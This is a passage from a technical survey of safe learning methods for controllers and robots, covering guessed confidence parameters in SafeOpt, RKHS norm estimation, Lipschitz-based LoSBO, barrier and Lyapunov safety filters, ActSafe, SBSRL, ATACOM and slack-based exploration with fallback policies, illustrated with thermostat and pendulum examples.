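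The drone also learned to fly a circle with a radius of one metre. The algorithm started with data at 1 metre per second and raised the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second. It treated speed as an extra input to the kernel, so tests at one speed also provided information about slightly higher speeds. At each stage, it chose the highest speed for which it had already identified a safe setting.

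*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) reports that an ordinary laptop chose each test in much less than a second, so the experiments could run without human intervention. These results made the method popular in robotics, and its setting of β = 2 was adopted along with it. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) also uses this setting, citing it as a common value in the literature.

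### What happens when β is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the proven β with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4. They attribute this to the size of the older proven values, which could prevent exploration altogether. But the safety guarantee holds only for a valid β, so none of these implementations had that guarantee.

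They first tested the bands alone to see whether this matters in practice. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the guess must have worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

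They then ran several versions of SafeOpt on 100 random functions, 10,000 times each, with up to 20 tests per run. The permitted probability of failure for the versions with a proven β was 1%. The final performance below is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum:

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
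|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven β, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven β, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven β, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With β set to 2, the constraint was broken in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. With the proven β and the true norm, no run on any function broke it. But when Fiedler and colleagues understated the norm as 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function did. The average violation rate across functions was 0.859%, within the permitted 1%. That doesn't reassure an engineer much, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the engineer has only one function and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

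These figures are compatible with the successes on real drones. If 4% of runs fail, an experimenter has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure in ten runs. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a guessed β can be a useful heuristic, but conclude that SafeOpt as used in practice is better described as cautious than as safe. Caution may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional crash. Where a single failure is unacceptable, the engineer cannot find a good β by trial and error, because the errors would be the failures the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

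The proven β also depends on using the right kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, the algorithm regularly broke the constraint because its model assumed the function changed more slowly than it did.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

Using the proven β instead would mean asking an expert for a bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases.

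One family of formulas computes the norm from exact values of f, as a limit over more and more points. Any finite number of points gives only a lower bound on the norm. For example, if f is exactly 1 and −1 at two points 0.2 length scales apart, the norm is at least 10, but f could have a much steeper spike elsewhere.

Other formulas break f down into simple components, such as waves of different frequencies, and add up their sizes, giving more weight to the rapid ones. These formulas show that rapid variation increases the norm. To calculate the norm this way, the engineer would have to know how much of each frequency f contains. For a function that maps thermostat settings to safety margins, nobody knows this before the tests.

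Much of machine learning doesn't have this problem. Many results on how fast a kernel method learns require only that the norm is finite, and the method itself doesn't use its value. But SafeOpt with a proven β needs a numerical bound on the norm for its formula before the first test.

A very large guess doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiment above, doubling the true norm stopped 68% of runs before they started. In the thermostat example, β is B + 3.7 after one test, and the tested setting reaches the threshold only if β is below about 6.9, so any norm bound B above 3.2 leaves the algorithm unable to expand from its starting point. An engineer who has no feeling for the norm also cannot tell whether 20 or 2,000 would be a cautious guess.

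Fiedler and colleagues conclude from this that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know about their field. Other assumptions may still help an algorithm learn quickly, provided it stays safe when they are wrong.

A Lipschitz constant is a better candidate by this standard because it limits how much the result changes per unit of the setting. It is also a weaker assumption. With the kernel used above, a norm of at most 10 implies that f changes by at most 10 per length scale, but an engineer who knows only the steepest slope cannot bound the norm. A V-shaped function can have a gentle slope everywhere, yet no finite sum of smooth bumps reproduces its sharp corner, and its norm relative to this kernel is infinite.

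### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues built Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) on this principle. It keeps most of SafeOpt but computes the safe set without the Gaussian process. The user supplies a safe start, a Lipschitz constant L and a noise bound E, which is the largest possible difference between a reading and the true value.

Suppose LoSBO tests a setting x₁ and gets the reading y. The true value f(x₁) is then at least y − E. At a setting x whose distance from x₁ is d, the value can be lower by at most Ld, so

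f(x) ≥ y − E − Ld

If h is the safety threshold, x is certainly safe whenever y − E − Ld is at least h. LoSBO adds all such settings to its safe set. They are the settings within a distance of

(y − E − h) / L

from x₁. The proof that every test is safe takes one more step. The settings in the initial safe set are safe by assumption. If all settings in the current safe set are safe, the inequality shows that all newly added ones are safe too, and LoSBO only ever tests settings from this set.

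The guarantee is certain, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. It also doesn't depend on the kernel, the norm or β. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to test next, but a bad prediction can only waste a test. The user can therefore adjust β freely, even during a search.

In the thermostat example, suppose the reading is 1.2, the noise bound 0.1, the threshold 0.5 and the slope limit 2. The certified distance is (1.2 − 0.1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.3. The true value at the tested setting is at least 1.1, and within that distance it can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it stays at 0.5 or above.

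If the true slope can be as steep as 4, the same calculation is dangerous because the value could fall by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, from 1.1 to −0.1, putting the room a tenth of a degree past its limit. With the right slope limit, LoSBO would have certified a distance of only 0.15. Fiedler and colleagues' principle helps here because an engineer can at least discuss whether a slope of 4 is plausible.

Noise can also cause false alarms. A setting with a true value of exactly 0.5 is safe, but its reading can be as low as 0.4, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise bound E to avoid this. In the example, doubling E would reduce the certified distance from 0.3 to 0.25.

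On the same 100 functions, LoSBO never broke the constraint and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the proven β and the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the better performance to β = 2, which makes LoSBO search optimistically without affecting safety.

The comparison does give LoSBO knowledge that an engineer would not have. Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope from the test functions and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO works with a nearly perfect slope limit, but not how close an engineer's estimate would be to that limit. SafeOpt had the same advantage, since it received both this slope limit and the exact norm.

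There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck on some unusual functions, although they did not come across any.

Both algorithms become impractical with more than about three settings to tune, because they have to check a grid of candidates. With 100 values per setting, three settings give a million combinations and six give a trillion. A variant of LoSBO avoids the grid. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the tested settings, and it searches inside each ball separately. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten settings.

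Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that Menn and colleagues used a Lipschitz-based method to tune a car's steering controller, but adds that finding a valid Lipschitz constant in practice is "not trivial".

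### Can data supply the norm instead?

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, make the same objection more strongly. They consider a Lipschitz constant, the slope limit that LoSBO needs, about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. LoSBO also needs a noise bound, and both are usually unknown.

Fiedler and colleagues would agree about estimation, which they reject for both quantities. Estimating a slope requires tests, and those tests must be safe before the estimate is available. The disagreement is over whether an engineer can know a slope limit before any tests.

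An example from Tokmak and colleagues suggests that judging the smoothness of an unknown function can be very hard. Suppose a controller has a setting a, and each step multiplies a deviation by a. With a = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. Any valid slope limit would have to allow for this large difference in outcome from a change of only 0.0002 in the setting. The steepest part of such a function lies in the unsafe region, where nobody has taken measurements.

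Tokmak and colleagues use the example to argue for local norms, because a function may be smooth around the settings tested so far and vary sharply elsewhere. Their algorithms estimate separate norms for smaller regions around those settings, which often allows bolder exploration than one norm for the whole range.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) presented the first version of this approach. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the readings and computes the norm of its mean, which tends to be lower than the true norm. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms then predicts the true norm from this value and how densely the tests cover the range.

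The algorithm checks this prediction against random functions that match the readings so far to within the noise. Each function is a sum of bumps, some fixed by the readings and the rest random, so its norm is easy to compute. The algorithm aims for a bound that exceeds the average norm of these functions by a statistical margin. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, this criterion required a bound of 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

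The result is an upper bound only if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the random bumps are too small. They proved a guarantee for the norm estimate but not for the safety of the whole algorithm. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright, the algorithm ran 15 tests without a failure.

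The 2025 successor adds the missing safety proof and replaces the average with a stricter criterion. It generates 1,000 random functions and discards some of those with the largest norms as outliers. The largest remaining norm becomes the bound, unless the neural network predicts a higher one. With the values Tokmak and colleagues chose, a statistical theorem allows the algorithm to discard nearly 80 functions. With 99% confidence, the bound then has at least a 90% probability of exceeding the true norm.

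Combining this 90% with the 99% reliability of the confidence band gives an 89.1% probability that all tests are safe, so about one run in nine could include a violation. An engineer could require a higher probability by changing the values, but exploration would be slower.

The algorithm did much better than that in tests, underestimating the norm for only 2 of 200 artificial functions. On one function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the constraint when given a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when given a norm of 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting without being given the norm.

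Tokmak and colleagues also tried it on six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk. They first trained a policy for each task with ordinary reinforcement learning, then changed the simulation, for instance by adding wind. The algorithm adapted each policy by adding a constant correction to its actions, and it improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. On a real Furuta pendulum, it improved the controller over the course of 30 tests, all of them safe.

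This approach still needs prior knowledge, because the proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. In reality, the true function is fixed, and nobody knows what distribution it came from. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. In most of their experiments, they built the random functions from 500 bumps for the whole range of settings, and fewer for the smaller regions, with weights between −1 and 1, which allows norms of up to 500. The user no longer has to guess the norm, but does have to choose the number and size of the bumps, along with the kernel.

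They argue that their assumption is still better than SafeOpt's, because it covers a wide range of functions and the bound adjusts as data come in. The test with 200 functions supports this only in part, since those functions were also random sums of bumps and so resembled those the algorithm generates. The test provides little evidence about functions with a sudden drop that the readings have missed, because if all the readings come from a smooth region, the random functions that fit them can be smooth too.

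In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, members of both groups (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) state that finite data can in general give only an underestimate of the norm, and that the heuristics in use invalidate all safety guarantees. They offer a new method for functions that are smoother than the kernel requires. It measures the function on finer and finer grids and, for each grid, computes the norm of the simplest function through the points. These norms approach the true norm at a predictable rate.

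Suppose the squared norms are 60, 80 and 90 for grid spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each halving of the spacing adds half as much as the previous one, so the squared norm should approach 100 and the norm 10. The method fits such a curve to the data and extrapolates it to a spacing of zero.

The method of Wenzel and colleagues requires noise-free measurements, and every input must be safe to test. An engineer can realistically meet these requirements when replacing a slow computer-based controller with a fast approximation, if the original can be queried offline, but not when tuning a drone or a thermostat in operation. The method also doesn't cover the kernel used in the thermostat example, because that kernel is infinitely smooth and the theory for such kernels isn't developed enough yet.

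When tuning a real machine, many researchers still assume that the norm is known. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) requires an upper bound on the norm for every agent, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) requires the norm itself.

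## Can an expert supply a model of the system and bound its error?

Engineers often know more about a machine than how smoothly it behaves. They can write down equations for a pendulum, a drone or a robot arm before the first test, and they usually have some idea of where those equations go wrong. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, split the dynamics into two parts to use this knowledge. Berkenkamp does the same in his thesis and writes

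x' = h(x, u) + g(x, u) + w

where h is the nominal model, g is its error and w is random disturbance. The expert supplies h as a formula or a program. Nobody knows g, but the expert states how large it can be.

For the heater, the nominal model could be x' = 0.9x + u, correct to within half a degree, where x is the current deviation from 20 °C, x' is the next deviation and u is the heater setting. At 22 °C, the expected next deviation is between 1.3 + u and 2.3 + u, so the room stays between 15 and 25 °C for every u from −6.3 to 2.7.

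The two parts usually rest on different evidence:

| Source of the nominal model | What it provides | Where a bound on the error could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook physics | Equations of motion | Ranges for masses, lengths and friction |
| Data sheets | Weights, dimensions, motor strength | Manufacturing tolerances |
| Simulator | A predicted next state for any state and action | Comparison with the real machine |
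| Recorded runs | A model fitted to the data | Prediction errors on runs left out of the fit |

Control engineers used such bounds long before anyone combined them with learning. In robust control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the engineer looks for one controller that works for every error within the bound and then keeps it unchanged. A learning method starts from the same bound and shrinks it as data come in. Berkenkamp trains a Gaussian process on the differences between the observed next states and those that h predicts. His confidence band for g requires a bound on g's RKHS norm, which engineers cannot readily supply. A good nominal model makes that bound easier to supply, because the remaining error is usually smaller and simpler than the full dynamics.

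Predicting one step ahead is not enough for safety. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. There are three common ways to use a model with an error bound to keep a system safe over many steps.

### Invariant sets from a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function v assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a pendulum around its resting position. If a policy is certain to lower v at every step, v never rises above its starting value. The states with v(x) ≤ c then form an invariant set, which the system never leaves under that policy. If the whole set lies within the safety limits, the policy is safe from any starting point in it.

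Take v(x) = |x| for the heater and the policy u = −0.4x. The nominal model predicts a next deviation of 0.5x. With the error of up to half a degree, the next deviation is at most

0.5|x| + 0.5

This is smaller than |x| whenever the room is more than one degree from its target. A room at 25 °C will be at 23 °C or below one step later, and a room within one degree of the target stays within one degree. The range from 15 to 25 °C is therefore invariant if we ignore the disturbance w. With an error bound of 3 degrees, a room at 25 °C could be up to 5.5 degrees from the target one step later by the same calculation. The range allows only 5, so the proof fails, although the policy may still be safe.

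Berkenkamp built a learning algorithm on this check. It repeats four steps:

1. It improves the policy, with a penalty wherever v might not decrease.
2. It finds the largest c for which v certainly decreases at every state with v(x) ≤ c. It checks a grid of states and adds a margin, calculated from Lipschitz constants, for the gaps between them.
3. Among the actions that certainly keep the system inside this set, it picks a state and action whose outcome is very uncertain.
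4. It tries that action and updates the Gaussian process.

Berkenkamp tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. He deliberately used a poor nominal model that was linear, had too low a mass and left out friction. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly on the true pendulum and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, all of them safe, the algorithm had certified a much larger region and found a policy that returned the pendulum to upright far more quickly. As in his drone experiments, he set β to 2 rather than to the proven value.

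The grid limits this method to systems with few state variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the pendulum's angle and speed has 10,000 points, while a grid for a drone with 13 state variables would have 10²⁶.

### Correcting actions with a barrier function

A Lyapunov function forces the system towards a target. Often it is enough to keep the system from crossing a boundary, and a control barrier function does only that. Let k(s) be zero at the boundary, negative on the safe side and positive on the unsafe side. The barrier condition limits how fast k may rise:

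dk/dt ≤ −αk

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the safe region, −k is large and the system may move freely. At the boundary, k must not rise any further.

Suppose a robot has to stop before a line in front of a wall, and let −k be its distance from the line. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from three metres away and up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. If the learning algorithm proposes 2 m/s at half a metre, a safety filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, the nearest value that satisfies the condition.

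The model enters because the filter has to know how an action changes k. If the state changes at the rate f(s) + G(s)u, the filter solves

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to ∇k(s) · (f(s) + G(s)u) + ε ≤ −αk(s)

Here ∇k(s) describes how k changes with the state, and ε is the most that model error can add to k's rate of change. If the robot can move up to 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, ε is 0.2 and the filter allows only 0.3 m/s at half a metre. At 0.1 metres, the filter makes the robot back away at 0.1 m/s.

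The condition can also become impossible to satisfy. A robot moving at 3 m/s towards a wall three metres away has to decelerate at 3 m/s² to keep satisfying it. If the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the filter will soon have no valid action available. The expert therefore has to choose k and α with the limits of the motors in mind, which takes more knowledge than saying where the wall is.

A filter can be added to any learning algorithm, but *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that it can make exploration arbitrarily bad. In an example by Berkenkamp, a learner chooses among three policies. The first has the highest reward but is unsafe, the second is safe and good, and the third is safe and poor but resembles the first. If the learner doesn't know the constraint, it keeps proposing the first policy. The filter replaces that policy with the third, which is the closest safe one,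 so the learner never tries the second.

### Planning with a way back

Predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. Berkenkamp makes this safe by requiring every plan to end in a safe region, where a known controller can take over. For each step of the plan, the algorithm computes an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the true state with high probability. A plan is acceptable only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region. If the algorithm finds no acceptable plan at the next step, for example because new data have made its model less favourable, it finishes the previous plan and then switches to the known controller.

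Uncertainty grows along the plan. If the heater follows a fixed list of settings, the error is up to 0.5 degrees after one step. Nine tenths of it carries over to the next step, which adds up to another 0.5, so the total can reach 0.95 after two steps and about 2 after five. It eventually approaches 5 degrees, which uses up the entire permitted range. If the controller also corrects deviations from the plan with an extra −0.4 units of air per degree, only half of each error carries over and the total never exceeds one degree. The planned temperature then only has to stay between 16 and 24 °C. Brunke and colleagues call the band around the plan a tube, and many robust predictive control methods rely on one.

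Berkenkamp's pendulum experiments show the same trade-off. With one-step plans, the algorithm could barely leave the safe region. Four-step plans gathered the most information within 300 tests, but with five steps the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region. Planning two paths at once, one to gather information and one to return to safety, also helped, as long as both began with the same action.

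The experiment assumed more knowledge than an engineer would have. Berkenkamp calculated the safe controller and its region from the pendulum's true equations, and only the planner used a model with the wrong mass and no friction.

### Choosing policies that are safe in every plausible model

These three mechanisms protect individual states and actions. ActSafe instead certifies whole policies, each of which must keep its expected total cost over an episode below a limit d. As prior knowledge, it needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics and another for the cost, a kernel with a norm bound, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. The ActSafe paper suggests taking that policy from a simulator or from demonstrations.

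The algorithm keeps the set of all models that fit the data and permits a policy only if its cost under the worst of these models is at most d. In the first phase, it ignores the reward and chooses the permitted policy whose path leads through the most uncertain states. This shrinks the set of models, so more policies become permissible. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best the algorithm could reach by safe steps.

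In its first experiments, ActSafe used Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. It incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average model instead of the worst-case one broke the constraints, and so did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. Because ActSafe was more cautious, its final reward was lower than either's.

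Gaussian processes become too slow for camera images, so a second version of ActSafe uses several neural networks and treats differences between their predictions as uncertainty. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, it had far fewer safety violations than three other safe learning methods. One of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but had many more violations. Untrained networks contain no information about the environment, however, so As and colleagues gave every method 200,000 steps of practice during which violations did not count, which they compare to an initial period under supervision. This practice made up less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot, someone would have to prevent accidents during it.

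### Checking a sample of possible worlds

Finding the worst model in an infinite set is generally intractable, so ActSafe approximates it. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL; Vignola et al., May 2026) checks a finite number of models instead. A nominal model and a known bound B on the norm of its error define the problem class. As before, this class must contain the true dynamics, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, in every member.

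SBSRL draws M complete models from a Gaussian process centred on the nominal model. As data come in, it trims each one to fit the current confidence band. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in all M models. The policy must also pass through states uncertain enough to be informative. Exploration ends when no safe policy passes through such states.

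The safety proof needs at least one of the M models to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. The tightened limit covers the remaining difference. For a system with n state variables and a permitted failure probability δ, this requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness increases. Even if φ were zero, a system with two state variables and δ = 0.01 would need the following number of models:

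| Norm bound B on the model error | Models needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | about 250 |
| 3 | about 37,000 |
| 5 | about 330 billion |

An expert who chooses a large B to be safe can therefore make the guarantee require more computation than any computer can perform. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models required can be very large, but report that far fewer suffice in practice. They used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

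On the same pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, because it could pursue reward from the first episode whenever the best policy was also informative. For speed, these runs drew a new random model at every time step, which the proof does not cover. Of two slower variants with complete models, one had no violations and the other had small ones on the cart.

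Vignola and colleagues tested the neural-network version on five harder simulated tasks, including a racing car, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting models on the same recorded data and ran SBSRL five times from each, for a total of 25 runs. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while MBPO, a standard method without a safety mechanism, exceeded it in some tasks.

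SBSRL was also tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, it improved on the initial policy and kept the cost within its limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and the limit deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres, so the result shows only that the car avoided heavy crashes.

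### Can a simulator serve as the model?

When a simulator serves as the nominal model, its error g is the gap between the simulator and reality. In the method of Vignola and colleagues, B must cover that gap.

It is hard to obtain such a B by comparing the simulator with the real heater. Suppose they never differ by more than 0.3 degrees in 1,000 trials. This result is little evidence about states that the trials did not cover, and a learning agent is likely to reach such states because it keeps changing its policy. Even a tolerance that holds in every state would not supply the B that the proof requires, because B bounds the norm of the error. With a kernel whose value is 1 for identical inputs, B = 0.5 implies that the simulator is never off by more than 0.5 degrees, but an error that is always below 0.5 degrees can still change abruptly and have a much larger norm.

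On the real car, Vignola and colleagues used data in place of the bound. Before learning began, they fitted the neural networks to 25,000 recorded steps of real driving under a safe but suboptimal policy. These networks have no kernel and therefore no B. Vignola and colleagues state that their proof does not carry over, so whether five networks disagree enough to cover the true dynamics has to be tested empirically. They mention transfer from a simulator as an alternative, but all their experiments with neural networks began with recorded data. To imitate such a transfer, As and colleagues trained ActSafe's model on one version of a simulation and then changed the dynamics. This tests the method on a gap that the experimenters chose, which may be smaller or simpler than the gap between a simulator and a real system.

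Another approach requires an accurate model of only the part of the system that the safety constraints involve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to play air hockey. How a puck bounces is hard to simulate, but the safety constraints concern only the arm, which must not hit the table or exceed its joint limits. Errors in the simulated puck make the robot play worse but don't endanger the arm. The arm could therefore continue learning on a real table, with a safety mechanism that needs an accurate model of only the arm.

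### Robots with known dynamics and constraints

That mechanism is called ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". It assumes that an expert can supply both the dynamics and the constraints as formulas. Each constraint has the form k(s) ≤ 0, as with a barrier function. ATACOM adds a variable μ that measures the remaining distance to the boundary, so that

k(s) + μ = 0

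In the enlarged space of states and distances, this equation describes a surface, the constraint manifold. Every point on it corresponds to a safe state. The system stays safe if it only ever moves along the surface, so ATACOM converts each action into such a movement:

safe action = drift correction + error correction + B(s) · proposed action

The drift correction cancels uncommanded motion towards the boundary, for instance when an obstacle is approaching. The error correction is zero unless something has pushed the system off the surface. The matrix B(s), which is unrelated to the norm bound, turns the proposed action into a direction along the surface.

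For a robot that drives towards a wall and controls its speed directly, one simple version of ATACOM multiplies the proposed speed by μ/√(1 + μ²), where μ is the distance to the wall in metres. If the learner proposes 1 m/s, the robot moves at 0.89 m/s from two metres away, at 0.45 m/s from half a metre and at 0.10 m/s from ten centimetres. A barrier filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces the rest, whereas ATACOM reshapes all actions smoothly. The learner can therefore choose any action at random, and ATACOM doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. It also doesn't need an initial safe policy.

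In a simple simulation with a fixed obstacle, Liu and colleagues trained robots 25 times with each of several settings, and no robot hit the obstacle during training. With the most cautious setting, the robot moved so slowly near boundaries that it failed to reach its target in time. A less cautious setting improves learning but requires more frequent control decisions, because the robot drifts off the surface between decisions.

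Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, put ATACOM behind π0, a large neural network that controls robots from text commands. They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations in which a person steered a Franka arm to put fruit and balls into a box. Without ATACOM, the arm frequently hit the table and knocked over obstacles. With ATACOM, every run was safe, and neither π0 nor its training had to change. The average times for successful runs were:

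| Task | π0 alone | π0 with ATACOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, easy | 26 s | 24 s |
| Balls, medium | 23 s | 30 s |
| Mixed objects, hard | 22 s | 22 s |

The arm succeeded more often in the easy task with ATACOM, because it no longer hit the table and could grasp the fruit properly. In the other two tasks, where it had to work around obstacles, it succeeded somewhat less often than without ATACOM. In a simulated air hockey task with another network, Octo, the robot broke its safety limits throughout training without ATACOM but stayed within them when ATACOM was used.

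These results depend on the constraints being correct. Tölle and colleagues represented the arm by spheres and each obstacle by a box calculated from camera images. They marked the objects themselves so that the boxes would be reliable in every test. If a box is too small or an object is missing, ATACOM does not keep the arm away from whatever was left out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses learned functions for the distance to complicated shapes, so the expert doesn't have to write formulas, but the constraint is then also an estimate.

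Liu and colleagues identify several other limits:

- The robot needs at least as many independent controls as there are constraints at their boundary at the same time. In simulations with ten moving obstacles that could go as fast as the robot, it sometimes had no safe action left and collided.
- Obstacles that could move up to 50% faster than the robot also caused collisions, even when the robot knew their exact speeds.
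- Treating moving obstacles as stationary at each step worked poorly. Estimating their speed from successive positions worked almost as well as knowing it, except with fast obstacles.
- If disturbances are limited in size, so are the violations, but they can still happen.

ATACOM suits robot arms because the model it requires is often simple. Many arms come with a controller that closely follows commanded joint speeds. An engineer can then predict where the hand will go from only the link lengths and joint angles, which are easy to measure.

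### Who can vouch for the error bound?

An engineer can justify some error bounds by measurement. The pendulum in Berkenkamp's predictive control experiment weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 metres long. Suppose the engineer is sure only that the mass is between 0.1 and 0.2 kg, which can be checked by weighing the pendulum. If all the mass is at the end of the rod, a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates the pendulum by between 20 and 40 radians per second squared. A nominal model with a mass of 0.15 kg predicts 26.7, so it is off by at most 13.3.

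But this bound covers only the error the engineer thought of. The pendulum also has friction, which slows it by 2.7 radians per second squared when it turns at 1 radian per second. At a torque of 0.1 newton-metres, the uncertain mass accounts for an error of at most 1.3, so the friction alone takes the true system outside the bound. Knowing the mass more precisely would make the problem worse, because the bound would tighten and the friction would remain.

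Gaussian processes are popular partly because they can represent errors that nobody specified in advance, such as unmodeled friction. To be sure that the confidence band contains these errors, however, the expert has to bound the norm of an unknown function, with no scale for judging how large that norm should be. The most defensible bounds therefore cover errors that engineers can list and measure, such as those in the geometry of a robot arm. Errors from contact, air flow and wear are much harder to bound.

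A safety margin can cover forgotten effects only up to a certain size. The heater policy u = −0.4x keeps the room within its limits for any model error of up to 2.5 degrees, and the stronger policy u = −0.9x does so for errors of up to 5 degrees. No policy can guarantee this for larger errors, because the error alone could move the room from its target temperature past a limit in a single step.

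## Can an expert supply a policy that is already safe?

An engineer who cannot bound a model's error may still have a controller that works. For example, a thermostat may have kept a room within its temperature limits for years, and installing it did not require estimating an RKHS norm. A learning algorithm can use such a controller as a fallback policy, running it before it has any data and returning to it when a new action looks too risky.

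*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe starting policy as necessary. Its proof, like many others, also requires the expected cost of this fallback policy to be below the limit by a known margin (the slack). A fallback policy that only just meets the limit is safe to run but leaves no room to try anything riskier.

### How slack pays for exploration

Suppose each day is one episode, with a cost of 1 if the room leaves its permitted range that day and 0 otherwise. The limit on the expected cost is 0.10, so the room may leave the range on one day in ten on average. The old thermostat has an expected cost of 0.06, which leaves a slack of 0.04. A new policy might be better, but given what the agent knows so far, the new policy's expected cost could be as high as 0.20.

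The agent cannot run the new policy every day. It can choose at random each morning, though, and pick the new policy with probability p. The expected cost is then at most

0.20p + 0.06(1 − p)

This stays within 0.10 as long as p is at most 0.04/0.14, or 28.6%. The permitted share is always the slack divided by the difference between the new policy's worst-case cost and the fallback policy's cost. With the same new policy and other thermostats, it would be:

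| Cost of the fallback policy | Slack | Largest share of days for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 44.4% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 28.6% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

As data come in, the new policy's worst-case cost can fall, and the agent can then run that policy on a larger share of days. Once the agent can rule out a cost above 0.12, it may run the new policy on two days in three. Once it can rule out a cost above 0.10, it may run the new policy every day.

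The calculation works for limits on expected cost because the expectation averages over both the morning's random choice and the weather. On a day when the new policy runs, the risk can still be 20%, twice the limit. If the pipes must never freeze, averaging doesn't help, because a policy that might freeze them could do so on any day it runs, even if it rarely runs.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

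DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". Bura and colleagues designed it for environments with a limited number of states and actions. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and works out a range of plausible transition probabilities from these counts. Before each episode, it searches for the best policy that meets the cost limit, with three adjustments:

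1. It adds a penalty to the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of the same actions.
3. It evaluates each policy under the most favourable of the plausible probabilities.

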